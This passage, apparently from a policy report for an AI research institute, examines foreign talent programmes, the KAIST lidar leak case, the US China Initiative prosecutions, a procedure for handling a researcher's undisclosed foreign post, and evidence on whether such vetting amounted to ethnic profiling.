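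The same laboratory contract from a Swiss university would not be malign under American law unless the university or programme was on the 1286 list, but the institute would still have a senior researcher with a secret second employer. An institute's own policy should therefore object to the terms wherever the sponsor is, and use the sponsor's country to decide how closely to look.

### The KAIST lidar case

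A South Korean court case shows how such an arrangement can go wrong at a public institute. The defendant, whom the courts named only as Lee, was a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST. He had worked there for 20 years when, in February 2017, he became co-director of a joint teaching programme with a university in Chongqing, China. Asia Economy's *Supreme Court Confirms 2-Year Prison Sentence for KAIST Professor* reports that the Chinese government selected him for the Thousand Talents Plan that May, and that his selection appeared in his department's newsletter.

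Education Roadmap's *Professor Jailed For Leaking Sensitive Technology To China*, a reprint of a University World News article, gives the fullest account of the terms. Lee had agreed to transfer the rights to nine patents and three papers to the Chongqing university in return for 23.8 million yuan, then about $3.3 million, in grants, expenses and salary. He told KAIST that the work was ordinary international collaboration and did not mention the money. He also falsely told a Korean funding programme that he had switched from lidar to "LiFi", a less sensitive technology that sends data by light. Lidar measures distance with laser beams, and many self-driving cars depend on it.

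From November 2017 to February 2020, Lee uploaded research files to a cloud folder shared with KAIST researchers and more than 30 professors and researchers in Chongqing. Prosecutors counted 72 files of experimental data, simulation results and summaries, some of them unpublished.

South Korea's intelligence service uncovered the arrangement in 2020, and prosecutors indicted Lee that September for violating laws on industrial technology and trade secrets, and for breach of trust, fraud and obstruction of business. The obstruction charge concerned false documents he had given KAIST to get permission for the work abroad.

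In August 2021 the trial court convicted the KAIST professor of leaking technology but acquitted him of fraud and obstruction. It sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for three years because his personal gain had not been large. In February 2024 an appeal court imposed the two years without suspension and also convicted him of obstruction. Reports differ on whether it convicted him of fraud. The Korea Times' *KAIST accused of leniency to professor who leaked LIDAR tech to China* (2024) reports that the judges gave weight to his hidden earnings, which they put at 1.5 billion won (about $1 million), and to his attempts to justify himself. Education Roadmap gives a lower figure, 875 million won, for his salary and subsidies from the Chinese government. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence on 30 May 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Two-year prison term upheld for KAIST professor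 who leaked autonomous tech* (2024).

The courts rejected Lee's argument that the files were basic research with no commercial use yet. Academics might well make the same argument about a half-trained model. The appeal court also noted that the government had designated lidar a national core technology in January 2018, two months after the uploads began. Research can become more sensitive partway through a project, so approving a collaboration only at the start is not enough.

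KAIST was slow to act. It did not question Lee's conduct after someone petitioned the government about him, and suspended him only after the state began investigating. He was still formally on the staff when the Supreme Court ruled. KAIST then said it would hold a disciplinary hearing.

KAIST knew that a Chinese programme had selected Lee, but apparently not what he had promised in return. He refused to give the contract even to the court. If KAIST had insisted on seeing it before giving him permission in 2017, it would have learned about the patents or had a clear reason to say no. A yearly check of who had access to the shared folder might also have raised questions, although outsiders from a partner university could easily have looked legitimate.

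### Whether participants transfer technology

Those who see the programmes as a channel for theft point to contracts like Lee's. The Senate staff report, excerpted by the USC US-China Institute, found that some Thousand Talents contracts forbade disclosure and required the Chinese government's permission to leave. Some encouraged recruits to lie on American grant applications, or to set up "shadow labs" in China that repeated their American research. One witness at the hearing on the report said recruiters could "know what's happening in American laboratories" before anyone else, according to The Diplomat's *US Senate Hearing Raises Alarm Over China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2019). Recruits also gave up the rights to whatever they developed under the contract. On this view, China gets early results from research that American taxpayers funded, and can then patent them.

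AI may make talent programmes more valuable. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the same commission as Khang that China uses these programmes to get AI expertise, and that it also acquires smuggled chips and copied models. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had applied to one such programme in Shanghai.

These contracts are good evidence of what some recruits agreed to, but they don't show how many recruits later handed over something they had no right to share. Court cases don't show this either, partly because American prosecutors have often charged participants with hiding their ties rather than with theft.

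The case that most participants do ordinary science rests on studies of Young Thousand Talents. CSET's *Chinese Talent Programs* looked at nearly 3,600 recruits and found that the vast majority had civilian job offers. A study in *Science* by Yanbo Wang, Dongbo Shi and colleagues compared 339 researchers who accepted the programme's offer with 73 who refused it. Those who accepted ranked in about the top 15% of early-career scientists, and those who refused ranked in the top 10%. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that over the next seven years the returnees published 27% more papers than comparable researchers who stayed abroad.

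Wang and Shi attribute the gain to more money and larger teams. The gain was largest in fields that need expensive equipment, such as chemistry, and did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics. If returnees had owed their success mainly to ideas taken from foreign laboratories, we would expect some gain in those fields too. Still, published papers are poor evidence about theft, because researchers who steal files are unlikely to report it in them.

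The two camps are largely describing different people. Young Thousand Talents required recruits to move to China full-time, which Wang says reduces worries about conflicts of interest. The main Thousand Talents Plan often let recruits keep their jobs abroad, and most of the alarming contracts concern such arrangements. So if wrongdoing is rare among full-time returnees, an institute can't infer much from that about a colleague who also has a laboratory in China.

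They also disagree about what counts as a loss. A researcher who moves to Shenzhen takes years of training along, which is lawful, though a government might regret it. Lohn regards the programmes as a threat but wants America to respond by admitting more foreign students and making them welcome. If a colleague decides to leave, an institute can do little beyond closing their accounts and getting the laptop back. If a colleague wants to stay and take a second post, the institute can ask to see the full contract, in the original language, before it agrees.

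## Telling a disclosure failure from theft: the China Initiative cases

An institute will sometimes discover that a researcher never reported a foreign post or contract. The researcher may have forgotten it, may have lied to protect a career, or may be hiding a theft. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted about two dozen academics over such disclosure failures. Several of the cases collapsed for reasons an institute could have found by asking a few questions.

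### From espionage to grant paperwork

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, announced the China Initiative in November 2018. *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a client note from the law firm Skadden, describes a programme led by the Justice Department's National Security Division to counter threats from China. Its main aims were to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. It also aimed to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning people who pass technology to China without being intelligence officers, such as university researchers.

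The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so outsiders compiled their own lists. MIT Technology Review published the most thorough one in December 2021. Its reporters counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, and found that nearly 90% of the people charged had Chinese heritage, a figure central to the later dispute over profiling. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main American law against stealing trade secrets. In 23 cases the main issue was what the reporters called research integrity, usually a failure to disclose a Chinese post or grant on a form. The department announced no such cases in 2018, but by 2020 they made up about half of new cases.

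The reporters also found 19 defendants whom prosecutors had linked to talent programmes. Prosecutors charged 14 of them over disclosure and accused none of the 14 of passing on intellectual property. Material may still have left their laboratories, because prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove. But investigators in these cases could get warrants for emails and computers, and a prosecutor with evidence of stolen files would have had good reason to use it.

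Disclosure cases were quicker to build than theft or espionage cases. To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors have to show that the information was secret, that its owner protected it, and that the defendant knowingly took it. Economic espionage also requires proof of a foreign link, which the judge found lacking in Linwei Ding's case. The best evidence of that link may come from intelligence sources that agencies don't want to expose in court. A disclosure case can start with a signed form and a Chinese university's web page that contradicts it.

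FBI Director Christopher Wray said in July 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. Andrew Lelling, who as US attorney in Boston had charged two of the best-known professors, wrote in December 2021 that the China Initiative had "drifted, and in some ways, lost its focus".

### Questions that nobody had asked clearly

FBI agents arrested Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in February 2020. Prosecutors said he had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology to get research money from NASA. By law, NASA may not fund cooperation with China or any Chinese-owned company.

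The jury could not agree on a verdict. Choate's *Professor Accused of Hiding China Ties from NASA Acquitted of All Charges* explains that the judge declared a mistrial after three days of deliberation, and that the government then announced a second trial. Hu's lawyers asked the judge to rule that the evidence was too weak for any jury to convict. Judges rarely grant this common request, but in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan did, acquitting Hu on every count.

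Varlan found no fraud because NASA had lost nothing. Hu did the research described in the contract, so the agency received "the benefit of its bargain", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Engineering Professor Acquitted* (2021). The government also couldn't show that Hu knew the restriction covered Chinese universities. NASA had said so in a 2015 notice, but the American Institute of Physics reports that Varlan doubted whether Hu would have known about it. The university had also given Hu reason to think the restriction didn't apply to him, since the "China Assurance" letter it sent with the grant applications stated that its faculty were not covered, according to VOA.

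The university had suspended Hu after his arrest and later dismissed him, but it took him back in 2022. The Knoxville News Sentinel reported from the trial that an FBI agent admitted having wrongly suggested to university officials that Hu was working for China's military. A university will take such a claim from the FBI seriously, but it can still ask what the evidence is and check its own forms.

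Unclear wording was also a problem in five visa fraud cases that the department dropped in July 2021. The defendants were Chinese researchers at American universities: Juan Tang, Chen Song, Xin Wang, Lei Guan and Kaikai Zhao, who was studying machine learning at Indiana University. Prosecutors said they had concealed ties to China's military when they applied for visas, on a form that asked whether the applicant had ever served in the military. Shortly before Tang's trial, her lawyers received a draft FBI report in which the bureau's analysts questioned whether that wording was clear to Chinese scientists at military universities, some of whom are civilians.

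The department said only that "recent developments" had made it reconsider. Officials also noted that the defendants had already spent about a year in jail or under court restrictions, longer than the likely sentence. The dismissals don't show that the five had no military ties. An institute deciding who may copy its model weights could reasonably want to know about a post at a military university, but it would have to ask about it clearly.

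### Answers that made no difference to the funder

A false statement to the American government is a crime only if it is material, meaning it could have influenced an official decision. This requirement decided the case of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas.

The investigation of Tao grew out of a dispute with a visiting scholar over authorship. Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. Tao* (2024) reports that she threatened to tell the FBI he was a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. But the Tenth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Kansas, wrote that Tao had in fact developed a relationship with a Chinese university and concealed it from his employer while doing research for the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

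Prosecutors brought ten charges against Tao, and all of them eventually failed, the last more than two years after his 2022 trial. The jury acquitted him of half the fraud charges it considered and convicted him of the rest, and of making one false statement. Thomas (2022) reports in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* that the trial judge then threw out the fraud convictions because the government had not shown a scheme to deprive the agencies or the university of anything of value. The remaining conviction concerned a form that Tao had filled in for the university.

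The appeal court overturned that conviction in July 2024 by two votes to one (Raymond, 2024, *Kansas researcher wins reversal of conviction in Trump-era China probe*). The order of events decided the appeal. *Ex-University of Kansas Professor Wins False Statement Appeal* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) explains that both agencies had received and funded the grant proposals before Tao submitted the form, and that the university never applied for more money afterwards. The form therefore could not have influenced a funding decision.

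Tao's acquittal didn't make his conduct acceptable to an employer. A university can discipline someone for lying on its own form even if the lie was not material to a federal agency. It should then treat the matter as an employment issue and be ready to defend its decision on those grounds. Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case* (2024) reports that Tao asked for his job back.

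The charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, never went to trial. FBI agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors said he had left Chinese posts out of a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. They also pointed to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the money was for a collaboration with MIT, not for Chen personally.

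MIT told its faculty that it would pay for Chen's defence, according to The Wire China, and close to 200 people signed a colleague's letter supporting him within about a week of the arrest. A judge dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022, after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain them, Thomas reported. Energy department officials had told prosecutors that the 2017 application didn't require the disclosures at issue and that the omissions would not have affected the grant. Prosecutors could have asked them about this before the arrest. An institute can ask a programme officer the same questions by email without naming anyone.

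### Lies that prosecutors could prove

Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan. It offered him up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2018 Defense Department investigators asked him about the plan, and he said that no one had ever asked him to take part. Later that year the National Institutes of Health, a major funder, questioned Harvard, which relayed his false assurance that he'd had no formal association with the Wuhan university after 2012.

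A jury convicted Lieber in December 2021 of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. He was not charged with stealing or passing on research. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. He had retired from Harvard by then, and in 2025 he joined Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, where he now works full time.

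Unlike in Hu's case, officials had asked Lieber a direct question and had documents to compare with his answer. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the department should still have kept his case separate from espionage cases. She wrote that grouping such cases together "does more harm than good", according to CSET's *DOJ’s China Initiative Under Scrutiny as Cases Fall Apart*.

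Zhengdong Cheng, a materials scientist whom Texas A&M University had dismissed in 2020, pleaded guilty in September 2022 to making false statements on a NASA grant application. Thomas reports that prosecutors dropped fraud and conspiracy charges in return. Cheng's sentence was the 13 months he had already spent in jail, a $20,000 fine and repayment of the $86,876 grant. Texas A&M employed him when NASA funded the research, so the university had its own reputation with the agency to consider.

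A jury acquitted Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, of lying to the National Science Foundation about a Chinese university, but convicted him of leaving a Chinese bank account off his tax returns. The judge had already thrown out two fraud charges. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $600 fine. His university would have learned very little from the verdict about the security of its research.

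### Convictions for taking secrets

Prosecutors also won cases of real theft during these years. The evidence in them was quite different.

| Defendant | Target | What the case was about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongjin Tan | An American oil company, his employer | Research files on battery technology | Guilty plea, 2 years |
| Li Chen and Yu Zhou | A children's hospital in Ohio, their employer | Methods for isolating exosomes, tiny particles that cells release | Guilty pleas, 30 and 33 months |
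| Xiaorong You | Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical, her employers | Formulas for the linings of drink cans | Jury conviction, 14 years, though an appeal court ordered a new sentencing |
| Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer | GE Aviation | An attempt to get aircraft engine designs | Jury conviction, 20 years |
| Haitao Xiang | Monsanto, his employer | An algorithm that advises farmers on soil nutrients | Guilty plea, 29 months |

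Xiang's case most resembles the theft of a model. The day after he left Monsanto in June 2017, he bought a one-way ticket to China. Federal officers searched him at the airport, and investigators later found copies of the algorithm on one of his devices. They could identify the file and show that Monsanto had kept it secret and that he was carrying it away.

Chen and Zhou, a married couple, worked in the hospital's research institute for about ten years, so their case is the closest to that of a public laboratory. They set up a company in China to sell kits based on the hospital's methods and hid their interest in it from their employer. Someone who discovered the company on a Chinese business register would at first have had evidence only of an undisclosed tie. An institute that finds a hidden tie therefore has reason to check whether anything has left the institute, rather than dismissing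 the tie as a paperwork problem.

Xu, who did not work at GE, was looking for an insider there. In 2017 a Chinese university invited a GE engineer to give a talk, paid him $3,500 and introduced him to Xu, who used a false name. By the time Xu's requests became more specific, the FBI had found out, and the engineer helped agents lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. Until the first improper request, the engineer's dealings looked much like an ordinary academic visit.

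### Why the conviction rates differ

By December 2021, courts had convicted about a quarter of the people and institutions charged under the initiative, according to MIT Technology Review. That rate seems very low compared with the usual record of federal prosecutors. The Pew Research Center found that 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty in the 2018 fiscal year and that fewer than 1% went to trial and won.

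But these figures have different denominators. Pew counted defendants whose cases had ended that year. MIT Technology Review counted everyone charged, including people awaiting trial and Chinese hackers and officials whom American police are unlikely ever to arrest, so the remaining three-quarters were not all failed prosecutions.

Bloomberg also published an analysis in December 2021, covering only the 50 indictments then on the department's web page. In 19 of them (38%), prosecutors had accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations, and they had already dropped nearly half of those cases. This finding and the one-quarter figure can both be right, because the one-quarter figure measures convictions among all defendants rather than failed cases against academics.

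The conviction rate also depends on when it is measured. Of six professors (Hu, Tao, Chen, Lieber, Cheng and Xiao), four stood convicted in October 2022, a rate of 67%. Tao's successful appeal cut it to 50%. If only convictions for lying to the government about Chinese ties count, the rate is 33%, because Xiao's conviction was about a bank account. Six famous cases are not a fair sample, but any conviction rate for the initiative depends on the same choices of date and which convictions to count.

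None of these rates measures the share of researchers with an undisclosed tie who went on to steal something, which is what an institute would most like to know. Calculating that share would also require counting everyone whom investigators looked at and never charged.

### The department's defence and its 2022 review

Thomas notes that the department argued that academics who hid work in China were deliberately exploiting their employers and the agencies that paid for their research. On that view, a hidden contract is a harm in itself, because the funder can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. The department also stated that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China. These percentages are shares of the cases it chose to bring, so they partly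 reflect where investigators looked.

Officials thought deterrence mattered more than the number of convictions. In December 2020 John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that more than 1,000 researchers linked to China's military had left the United States after the FBI interviewed suspects in dozens of cities and arrested several that summer. If he was right, the departures probably did more to reduce any risk than all the trials of professors. The claim is hard to check because the Justice Department published no list. The State Department had also revoked more than 1,000 Chinese visas by September, and the pandemic was sending people home. Some of those who left may have been honest researchers frightened by the arrests.

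Demers's successor, Matthew Olsen, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech at George Mason University, Olsen (2022) said he believed that the department had acted on "genuine national security concerns", and that China's government "stands apart" as a threat. But he said that grouping cases under a China label had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He had also heard from scientists that the grant cases were discouraging research.

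Some accounts of the review go further than Olsen's speech. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Ends Trump-Era China Initiative* (2022), the review concluded that the focus on China and Chinese nationals raised unacceptable civil rights concerns. In the speech, Olsen criticised the perception of bias but did not say that particular prosecutors had acted from prejudice.

Under Olsen's changes, the National Security Division would closely supervise academic cases. It would consider the evidence of intent, whether the false statement was material, and the connection to national or economic security, then decide whether a civil or administrative remedy was more suitable than prosecution. If a researcher voluntarily corrected an omission and settled the matter with the funder, that would count against bringing criminal charges. Hu's and Chen's cases might well have failed those tests at the start.

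### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in the House of Representatives have tried to revive the programme by two routes, one of which was the annual spending bill. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a package with report language that instructed the department to restore the initiative's policies, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, called it necessary to counter China. More than 1,000 academics and over 80 advocacy organisations signed a letter against it, according to *Community Victory* (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2026). Congress removed the language in January 2026, before the spending bill became law.

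Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* then reported that the revival was over, but this was premature because a separate bill was already before the House. Its sponsor, Lance Gooden of Texas, had got an earlier version through the House in the previous Congress, but it never became law. According to wtfvote.us' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), the Judiciary Committee approved the new version by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026 and placed it on the House calendar on 15 June. It has had no recorded floor vote since, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

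The *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025) would set up a "CCP Initiative" (for Chinese Communist Party) inside the National Security Division for six years and require it to have its own resources. The bill would bring back the strategy for non-traditional collectors, whom it defines by what they do for a foreign government, not by nationality. The new programme's aims do not include grant paperwork, but the China Initiative's 2018 aims did not include it either.

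Prosecutors don't need a named programme to bring such cases. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that the country was in "an era of China Initiative 2.0". *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth 2026) reports that Fisher described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border, and that most had not led to charges. Fisher sees only the people who hire him, so the size of the increase can't be judged from his account, but it does show what may follow if an institute reports a suspicion to the authorities.

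### What to do on finding an undisclosed tie

Suppose a colleague at the invented 400-person institute sends the personnel office a link to a Chinese university's website. The site lists one of the 12 people who can copy the unreleased weights as a "distinguished professor", a position she has never mentioned.

The institute should secure the evidence before anyone confronts her. An administrator should save a dated copy of the web page and copy the access logs, which many systems delete after a month or two. Only a lawyer, a systems administrator and someone from the personnel office should handle the matter. Until they know more, they can let her account query the model but not copy the weights, which is easy to reverse and lets her keep working. They should also write down who sent the link and whether that person has a grievance, as Tao's accuser did. A grievance is a good reason to rely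 on documents, though it doesn't make the information false.

Next they establish what the institute asked. They need each form as it read on the day she signed it, any guidance she received, and the funder's rules at the time. If the form asked about "employment" and the title is honorary and unpaid, she may have answered truthfully. If the institute told her that the rule didn't apply to academics, as Hu's university told him, the institute is mostly at fault.

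They then find out what people knew. Her head of department may have approved the visit by email, or the title may come from an agreement between the two institutions. At KAIST, a department newsletter announced the Thousand Talents professor's selection. Next, they put the question to her directly in writing, ask for the full contract in the original language, and have a professional translate it. She should have time to get advice and a chance to correct the record. The institute should check her answer against the contract before passing it to a funder as its own assurance. Harvard gave the National Institutes of Health a false statement because it didn't do this.

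What she could access depends on when the tie began. If the contract dates from 2024 and she got access to the weights in 2026, the administrator has to reconstruct her permissions for each year, not just check today's. The list of what she could access should include models on loan from companies and shared folders that outsiders can open.

Finally, they check whether anything left the institute. If the institute keeps logs, a 140-gigabyte transfer to an outside address would stand out in most of them. Smaller transfers have to be compared with what her colleagues normally do, since researchers move files all the time. The logs won't show a conversation or a photograph of a screen, so the administrator can report at most that there is no sign of a removal.

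| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| No form asked clearly, or a manager already knew | Record the tie, fix the form, review whether the post conflicts with her access |
| The form asked clearly, she left the tie out, and there is no sign of a removal | Correct the record with the employer and funder; discipline if she did it on purpose |
| She denied the tie when asked directly, and the contract proves otherwise | Withdraw sensitive access, begin disciplinary action, take legal advice on telling the funder |
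| Unreleased weights or a lender's files went somewhere without permission | Preserve the evidence, tell any lender, call the police |

Some situations can't wait for these steps. If copying is under way, the administrator should cut off access at once and the lawyer should call the police the same day. They should do the same if there are signs that someone is threatening the researcher or her family, although she then needs help more than investigation. The lawyer should also check on the first day whether a law, a grant or a lender's contract sets a reporting deadline.

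In other cases, a week is probably enough for a first answer on all four points, and a fixed limit keeps caution from causing the kind of delay seen at KAIST. If the institute calls the police, it can then hand over dated forms, a translated contract and a list of files.

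## Checking whether vetting amounts to profiling

The steps for handling a hidden post are fair only if the institute would take them for any researcher. If it investigates a professor named Zhang over an honorary title in Wuhan and ignores a professor named Weber with a paid post in Moscow, it is profiling. Critics of the China Initiative made three claims: that investigators chose targets by ancestry, that rules written for everyone mainly affected one group, and that fear drove researchers away. Each claim needs its own evidence, since they are not necessarily all true or all false.

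### Whether investigators chose targets by ancestry

Nearly 90% of the people charged under the China Initiative had Chinese heritage, but that figure alone can't show whether investigators profiled them. The Justice Department picked those cases for their link to China, so even fair investigations would have produced many defendants of Chinese heritage. Cases under the Economic Espionage Act allow a better test, because prosecutors use it against people accused of stealing trade secrets for anyone, including competing American companies.

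*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers 190 cases under the act, with 276 defendants, from 1996 to 2020. Kim worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Court files don't usually record race, so his team classified defendants by name. People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants before 2009 and more than half afterwards.

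| Result | Western names | Asian names |
|---|---|---|
| No conviction, or only for false statements and similar offences | 11% | 26% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 23 months |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 51% | 80% |

Kim treats the first row as a measure of possible false accusation, but concedes that prosecutors drop charges for reasons other than innocence. He also couldn't compare the value of what people stole, which affects sentences. His most quoted finding, that as many as one in three Asian American citizens charged may have been innocent, is the weakest, because he assumed that defendants were citizens unless an indictment or press release gave another nationality. He counted 51% of Chinese-named defendants as American. Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, read further into the court papers of a similar set of cases and found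 that 36% were, so Kim probably counted some foreign nationals as citizens.

Fang and Li tried to separate prejudice from a reasonable belief that one group offends more often. They used the outcome test, which is based on how cases end. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, their cases against that group should fail more often.

In the model behind the test, a prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and loses *t* for each prosecution, so a case is worth bringing only if the chance of conviction is at least *t*. Would-be thieves respond to the risk of prosecution, and in equilibrium each group's conviction rate equals the *t* that prosecutors apply to it. A prejudiced prosecutor acts as if *t* were lower for the disliked group, so that group has a lower conviction rate. Among defendants whose cases had closed by June 2021, 69 of 99 with Chinese names pleaded guilty or lost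 at trial (70%), compared with 176 of 215 others (82%). Prosecutors therefore behaved as if *t* were 0.70 for defendants with Chinese names and 0.82 for everyone else.

The gap was about as wide when Fang and Li compared only American citizens, and Chinese Americans fared no better than Chinese nationals. These findings count against one innocent explanation, that prosecutors rush to charge foreigners who might leave the country.

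A known weakness of the test is that it compares average cases, while prejudice would show in borderline ones. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone with at least a 60% chance of conviction. If most cases against one group are near 65% and most against another are near 90%, the first group's cases will fail more often even though both groups face the same threshold. Fang and Li therefore looked separately at cases that seemed borderline, such as those in which a court convicted one defendant and cleared another, and found that Chinese-named defendants still did worse.

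A harder problem is that the model gives every conviction the same value. A prosecutor who thinks theft for China does more damage than theft for a rival in Ohio might accept a lower chance of winning, whatever the defendant's ancestry, and that would produce the same numbers as ancestry bias. Cases against people with Western names accused of stealing for China could distinguish the two explanations, but Fang and Li found only 17. Their results are decent evidence that prosecutors used a lower bar in these cases, and weaker evidence that ancestry was the reason.

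The most direct evidence of targeting concerns the Commerce Department's "threat management" unit. *Commentary on Andrew Kim’s White Paper*, by Gorski and Toomey, describes a July 2021 Senate committee report on the unit. The committee found that the unit had for years conducted baseless, discriminatory criminal investigations of employees of Asian descent, and that it had no authority to run criminal investigations.

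Agents questioned Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, for seven hours, partly about a 15-minute meeting in Beijing with a former classmate who had become a vice minister. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 and dropped the case five months later. An administrative judge afterwards noted that investigators had found no evidence she gave anyone secret information.

Gorski and Toomey are lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents another cleared scientist, Xiaoxing Xi, in a lawsuit against the government. The FBI had mistaken Xi's emails about his own published research for messages about a company's confidential device. Gorski and Toomey blame confirmation bias, in which an investigator who already suspects someone reads ordinary facts as signs of guilt. A personnel office can make the same mistake when reading Chinese-language search results.

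### Whether neutral rules fell mainly on one group

American funders' disclosure rules apply to ties with every country. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support, and the agency began asking them about particular grant holders. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and that 90% concerned China. The share was still about 90% in late 2024, according to *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’* (Tong, 2025).

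The burden clearly fell on people with ties to China, but some who hid such ties, such as Charles Lieber of Harvard, were not of Chinese ancestry. We can't tell from the figures whether enforcement was uneven without also knowing how many grant holders concealed posts in Germany or Japan, and how hard the NIH looked for them.

Allison Lerner, then inspector general of the National Science Foundation, defended the rules to Congress in 2021, saying that failing to disclose a foreign contract was more than a "paperwork error" because it could distort who gets public money. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, as later recognising that some government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

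Security clearances raise the same question. *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), a RAND review of the American clearance process, found that investigators can see or infer an applicant's race or ethnicity, that some questions and guidelines could disadvantage certain groups, and that staff get no specific training for dealing with applicants from different backgrounds. Because the government collects no demographic data in the process, RAND could identify where bias might enter but not whether it changed any decisions. An institute that keeps no such records will also be unable to answer a complaint of bias.

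### Whether fear drove researchers away

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them.

These percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues had no list of all such scientists to sample at random, and they ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Worried people were more likely to answer, and the authors warn that both main biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. During the pandemic, respondents also faced hostility outside work, where 83% had been insulted in the past year.

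The reasons people gave are more useful to an institute than the totals. Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms. An institute can address that fear by helping people fill in the forms and letting them correct errors without penalty.

Stanford SCCEI, a centre that studies China's economy, estimates that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. But the number who could leave was also growing, so these counts alone don't show that the rate of departure rose. Xie and colleagues found that returns to China were rising steadily long before the initiative. By 2018, three to five times as many people were returning each year as in 2005–2010, depending on field and seniority. The rise then sped up in most fields, and the initiative could explain only that acceleration.

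By the 2020s, scientists were also leaving the United States for other reasons, including Chinese money and American cuts to research funding. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong of CNN counted at least 85 scientists who left American posts for full-time ones in China from the start of 2024 into 2025, more than half a dozen of them AI experts. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (October 2026) described scientists going abroad because of the funding cuts. These cuts affect researchers of every background.

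Jun Liu, a statistician, left a tenured post at Harvard for Tsinghua University in 2025. Hu Xijin's column *华裔科学家正加速“叛离”美国，中国接得住吗？* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that the pay was no better but that Liu wanted to be near his mother and build a new department. After the move he had to cancel projects with Harvard colleagues, and he blamed anti-Chinese feeling in America for making joint work so difficult. It would be hard to classify his move as motivated by either fear or attraction.

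Some departures are also normal. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a quarter of US-trained scientists eventually leave the country (*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*). The study also found that the US keeps much of the benefit. When a scientist leaves, the American share of patent citations to their work falls from 70% to 50%, while the new country's share rises from 2% to 10%.

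In computer science, the field closest to AI, *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had started after 2018. These figures show that American departments kept hiring Chinese-descent computer scientists throughout the initiative, although the study treats the small share of experienced professors as a sign of damage.

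Studies of research output provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with co-authors in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. They used difference-in-differences, measuring how the gap between the two groups changed after the NIH investigations began, which removes influences that affected both groups equally. Those with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%.

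Citations can fall because the work got worse or because others became reluctant to cite it, and the study's data can't separate the two. The pandemic disrupted work with China in particular, though the gap had started to narrow in 2019, before the pandemic began. Asian and non-Asian scientists were affected about equally overall, but Asian scientists lost more citations on papers funded by the NIH or Chinese funders. This suggests that ties to China mattered more than ancestry, but that ancestry also mattered in some cases.

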